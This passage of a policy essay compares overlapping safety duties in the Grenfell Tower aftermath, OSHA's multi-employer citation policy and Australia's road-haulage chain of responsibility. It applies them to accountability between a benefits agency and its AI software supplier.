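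The Inquiry also recommended that a senior manager of the lead designer state, before work starts, that the firm has taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe. A director or senior manager of the main contractor would personally undertake to take all reasonable care. Contractors would need a licence to work on higher-risk buildings, and a single regulator would cover the whole construction industry.

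Much of this is unfinished. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists 30 of 61 recommendations as complete, including only 9 of the 28 on the construction industry. The government expects to finish all the remaining recommendations by the end of 2029. It has moved the Building Safety Regulator into a separate body that it plans to use as the basis for the single regulator, but it still needs legislation to create that regulator. It has not yet made the personal statements or the licences compulsory, and it is considering a range of options because the industry "has faced many changes recently". It also corrected its earlier response to one recommendation, which had wrongly stated that applications for higher-risk buildings already had to include a fire safety strategy.

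### The criminal investigation

On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police said it had passed files on 54 people and 20 organisations to prosecutors over the Grenfell Tower fire. According to LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges, including manslaughter*, the possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. Prosecutors expect to decide on charges before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire.

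The number of organisations involved partly explains the delay. Detectives examined the roles of about 15,000 people and 700 organisations. LBC's *Police seek to charge up to 57 individuals and 20 organisations* put the cost of the investigation at about £150 million by May 2026, when police had made one arrest. A manslaughter prosecution has to attribute the deaths to the conduct of particular defendants, which is slow when so many contributed.

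It may not be possible to hold some of those defendants accountable. Building Design's *Grenfell Inquiry report* notes that Studio E went into liquidation in 2020. The police also referred the housing ministry to prosecutors, but according to The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell*, the ministry is immune from prosecution, unlike the local council. Similarly, victims of Michigan's unemployment system could not sue the state for damages in federal court.

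### American building sites: four roles and one hazard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces, can cite several employers for the same hazard under its *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999). It does not have to decide first which firm was most at fault. A citation is a formal finding that an employer broke a safety rule, and it usually carries a financial penalty.

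The inspector first asks whether an employer has at least one of four roles:

- A creating employer caused the hazard.
- An exposing employer has staff who are exposed to it.
- A correcting employer is responsible for fixing it, for example because it has a contract to maintain safety equipment.
- A controlling employer has general authority over the site, including the power to make others fix hazards.

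The inspector then asks whether the employer did enough for its role. An exposing employer that cannot fix a hazard itself must ask the creating or controlling employer to fix it, warn its own staff, and take other reasonable steps to protect them in the meantime. If the danger is imminent, the employer may have to take its staff off the job.

Suppose a hoisting firm breaks a guardrail on the eighth floor one evening, after the day's last inspection, and tells nobody. Early the next morning, painters start work beside the gap. Their foreman sees it and asks the general contractor to repair it, but gives the painters no harnesses. An OSHA inspector arrives before the carpentry firm that maintains the guardrails has made its morning round.

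| Firm | Role | What it did | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoisting firm | Creating | Broke the guardrail and warned nobody | Yes |
| Painting firm | Exposing | Asked for a repair but did not protect its staff | Yes |
| Carpentry firm | Correcting | Inspected every floor twice a day and repaired damage promptly | No, because it could not reasonably have known |
| General contractor | Controlling | Had often found these painters without fall protection and only pointed it out | Yes, because it never made them comply |

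The hoisting firm would also have escaped a citation if it had kept everyone away from the edge and reported the damage. It had no authority to repair the guardrail, and its liability depends on what it did within its power. Neither firm can defend itself by showing that the other was at fault, whether for breaking the rail or for letting painters work without harnesses.

Inspectors also consider more than the wording of contracts. In one of OSHA's examples, a construction manager has no right under its contract to enforce safety rules, but it decides the order in which subcontractors work. A subcontractor asks to start after the guardrails are up. Because the manager's answer determines whether people work beside an open edge, the manager is a controlling employer despite the contract.

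The policy still lets a controlling employer rely to some extent on the firm it hired, so it need not inspect as often as that firm or know the trade as well. In another example, an electrician leaves one outlet ungrounded inside a closed box. The general contractor avoids a citation because it knew the electrician was competent, inspected the site often enough and asked whether the equipment was safe. Rydon relied on other firms just as heavily but made no serious effort to find out whether they were competent.

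OSHA adopted the policy informally in 1994 and formally in 1999, and has kept it despite many court challenges, according to Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure*. The penalties are modest, with a maximum of $16,550 for a serious violation in 2025. OSHA must normally issue a citation within six months of a violation, so firms learn quickly whether they face one, whereas the Grenfell investigation has taken more than nine years. But the penalty goes to the government, and a painter who fell through the gap would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

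### Australian road haulage: a duty that stays put

A lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel may have been working to a timetable that somebody else set. Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law, which applies everywhere except Western Australia and the Northern Territory, therefore places duties on a "chain of responsibility". The chain includes the driver's employer, the operator of the lorry, the scheduler, and the businesses that send, receive, pack, load and unload the goods.

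Since October 2018 each party in the chain has had to ensure the safety of its own transport activities, so far as is reasonably practicable. How much a party must do depends on its functions, on the risk to the public and on its capacity to control that risk. The law treats safety as a shared responsibility and adds several rules to stop the sharing from becoming an excuse:

- More than one party can have the same duty at the same time, and each must meet the full standard even if another party also has it.
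- Nobody can transfer a duty to someone else.
- A party must act to the extent that it can influence the matter. If it has signed an agreement that claims to remove its influence, the law treats it as still having the influence it would otherwise have had.

Suppose a supermarket orders a delivery from a warehouse 1,000 kilometres away and insists that it arrive by six in the morning. The haulage company can only meet the deadline if the driver skips a rest break. The haulage company is responsible for the schedule it accepted and cannot use the supermarket's demand as a defence. The supermarket has its own duty because it set the deadline, even though it never touches the lorry. The law also specifically forbids requests and contract terms that would push a driver to speed or drive while dangerously tired.

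Prosecutors can act before a crash, because failing to manage the risk is itself an offence. For the most serious breaches, the 2018 law set maximum penalties of A$3 million for a company and five years in prison for an individual. Executives of companies in the chain must also exercise due diligence to ensure that their company meets its duty, which puts them in a position similar to the one the Grenfell Tower Inquiry wanted for directors of contractors.

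### Applying these rules to an AI system

In the invented benefits case, the cleaner lost her payments because the agency's database listed one wage twice and the caseworker's screen did not show the duplicate. Under the American test, the agency and the software company would probably both be creating employers, since the agency kept the faulty records and the company designed a screen that hid the fault. The agency would also be an exposing employer, with claimants in place of staff.

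That role would give the agency the most definite instructions. If it could not change the screen itself, it would have to warn the people at risk, ask the company to make the change, and protect those people in the meantime, perhaps by telephoning claimants before stopping payments. If the danger were serious enough, it would have to stop using the tool. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the agency to suspend a risky system and inform the developer, but does not clearly require it to protect people in other ways until a less serious fault is repaired.

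The creating role would suit the software company. In one of OSHA's examples, a factory that leaves drums of chemicals uncovered can be cited even though only a visiting contractor's workers breathe the fumes. The factory's liability does not depend on the contractor's legal status. In Colorado, by contrast, the software company may owe a public agency no documentation, because the agency may not count as a deployer.

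Australia's haulage rules would help most with the terms between organisations. Under them, the software company could not use a contract to escape its duty by making the customer responsible for human review. Colorado's ban on indemnity is narrower, since it stops some contracts from shifting the cost of discrimination but leaves each party's duties unchanged. If the agency paid an outside firm to review several hundred flags a day per reviewer, it would be in the supermarket's position, because it would have set a pace that made careful review impossible.

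A matrix of responsibilities would be easy to add to a purchase contract. It would name one person for each oversight task, showing who decides the threshold, who watches the approval rate and who can switch the tool off at the weekend. The company and the agency would notice an empty row before the tool went live, which neither the American nor the Australian rules would guarantee.

### Where the comparison breaks down

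Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, examined AI that companies sell as an online service, which they expected to become the main way organisations use AI. The customer sends data to the provider's computers and gets a result back. Several features of these services have no close equivalent on a building site.

**The product changes after the sale.** A guardrail stays the same until someone damages it, and anyone walking past can see the gap. AI providers regularly update models that customers are already using, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that a customer may not be able to see the change or have the staff to reassess the system. OSHA's approach could in principle handle this, because it expects more frequent inspections where hazards change often. But a customer can only inspect changes it knows about, so a contract could require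 the provider to announce updates and let the customer test them first.

Updates can also destroy evidence. The Grenfell investigators keep more than 27,000 exhibits in a warehouse, some as small as nuts and bolts. If a provider has replaced the model that scored the cleaner's claim and kept no copy, nobody can examine it.

A general contractor can inspect the work on site, but customers of an AI service usually have no access to the model and often no information about how the provider trained and tested it. They also tend to have less bargaining power. A large provider may offer millions of customers the same take-it-or-leave-it terms, while each customer may depend on the service for its business. The customer, supposedly the controlling party, therefore has very little control. Cobbe and colleagues see the same mismatch in EU data protection law, which tends to treat the customer as the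 controller and the provider as a mere processor following its instructions.

The American example of the ungrounded outlet suggests a partial answer, in which a buyer would not be liable for a fault it could not have found by reasonable inspection, provided it had checked that the supplier was competent. The supplier would remain responsible because it created the hazard. This works only if the regulator can take action against the supplier, which may be in another country. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers also spread production across borders to take advantage of weaker laws.

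Every firm on a building site can find the others by asking at the site office, but companies in a chain of AI services may not know each other. Each may see only one or two links in either direction, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". The companies involved can also change with the data. A system that detects a face in a video might send the image to a second company's service to identify the person and then to a third company's service to raise an alert. If it detects no face, neither company is involved.

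The accountability horizon weakens any duty that depends on control, because a company may not know what it influences. There may be no single party able to assess the whole system, since a provider cannot assess the risks of uses it doesn't know about and a customer cannot assess a model it has never examined. The paper suggests tracking how data moves between companies and making providers check who their customers are, as banks do, but it presents these as partial measures and acknowledges that the problem is hard to solve.

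A review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, concludes from their paper that most proposed rules assume one party can control the system, when often none can. That may be too pessimistic for a benefits agency with one supplier. It is a more serious problem for an agency whose supplier builds on another company's general-purpose model, hosted by a third company. Later research has not settled how common such long chains are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* concludes that relatively little research has documented the relationships between the organisations in them.

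Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This is close to the Australian law, which also considers what a party knows, or ought reasonably to know, about a risk and the ways to reduce it. It makes sense to count knowledge where suppliers conceal things from each other, but if only actual knowledge counted, a company might prefer not to know how its customers use its product. The Australian law guards against this by also counting what the company should have found out.

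An injured painter has an employer on the site with a duty to protect her, and she can sometimes see the danger and stay away from it. A cleaner claiming benefits has no contract with the software company and does not know that its tool exists until her payments stop. This difference matters less for the other two industries, since people killed by a tired lorry driver usually have no contract with the supermarket, and Grenfell's residents had none with Rydon. Legislators can clearly impose duties to protect strangers. But breaching a duty under OSHA's policy or the Australian law leads mainly to a penalty, so a benefits claimant would need a separate right to compensation.

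### The cost of overlapping duties

Overlapping duties cost money because firms repeat each other's checks, keep records to prove they did them, and take legal advice. Some of the cost reaches the public through higher prices or slower services. A small agency might be unable to audit a software company, and a small software company with 200 customers could not easily supervise how each customer staffs its reviews. If both faced penalties for the same failure, the small company might leave the market to larger suppliers that can afford the paperwork.

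The Grenfell Tower Inquiry panel was unmoved by this kind of complaint. Thouria Istephan, an architect on the panel, acknowledged that its recommendations impose "new burdens and responsibilities" and made no apology for them, Scottish Construction Now reported. Imposing such burdens seems right for a building where people sleep, but less obviously right for an AI tool that sorts an agency's post.

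A more troubling objection is that extra duties can make each party less careful. Students who double-checked a robot's circuit boards missed more of its errors than students working alone, and the firms at Grenfell, whose duties already overlapped, behaved in a similar way. Rydon was responsible for the whole design, Studio E was required by contract to examine Harley's drawings, and building control had to approve the plans. Health and safety regulations also imposed duties on clients, designers and contractors. Each of these duties gave the other parties a reason to think that the work was being done.

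But the comparison does not show that a single duty-holder would have been safer. If the law had made Rydon solely responsible, a company whose staff did not understand the building regulations would have been the only check on the cladding. The firms lacked a clear idea of which decisions each had to make, and sharing a duty does not by itself provide one. New duties can even make the confusion worse. The Federation of Master Builders, a trade body for small building firms, complained that the Building Safety Act imposed general requirements on local builders without defining the competence they needed, and left them worried about which jobs they could still take on.

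OSHA limits both the cost and the inattention by giving employers different duties. The general contractor has to check that the electrician is competent, visit the site often enough and enforce the rules when it finds a breach, but it does not have to repeat the electrician's tests. Under an equivalent rule for the benefits tool, the agency would have to ask for evidence that the model works on claimants like its own, monitor how often its caseworkers disagree with the score, and insist on a repair when the figures look wrong. It would not have to re-test the software company's model.
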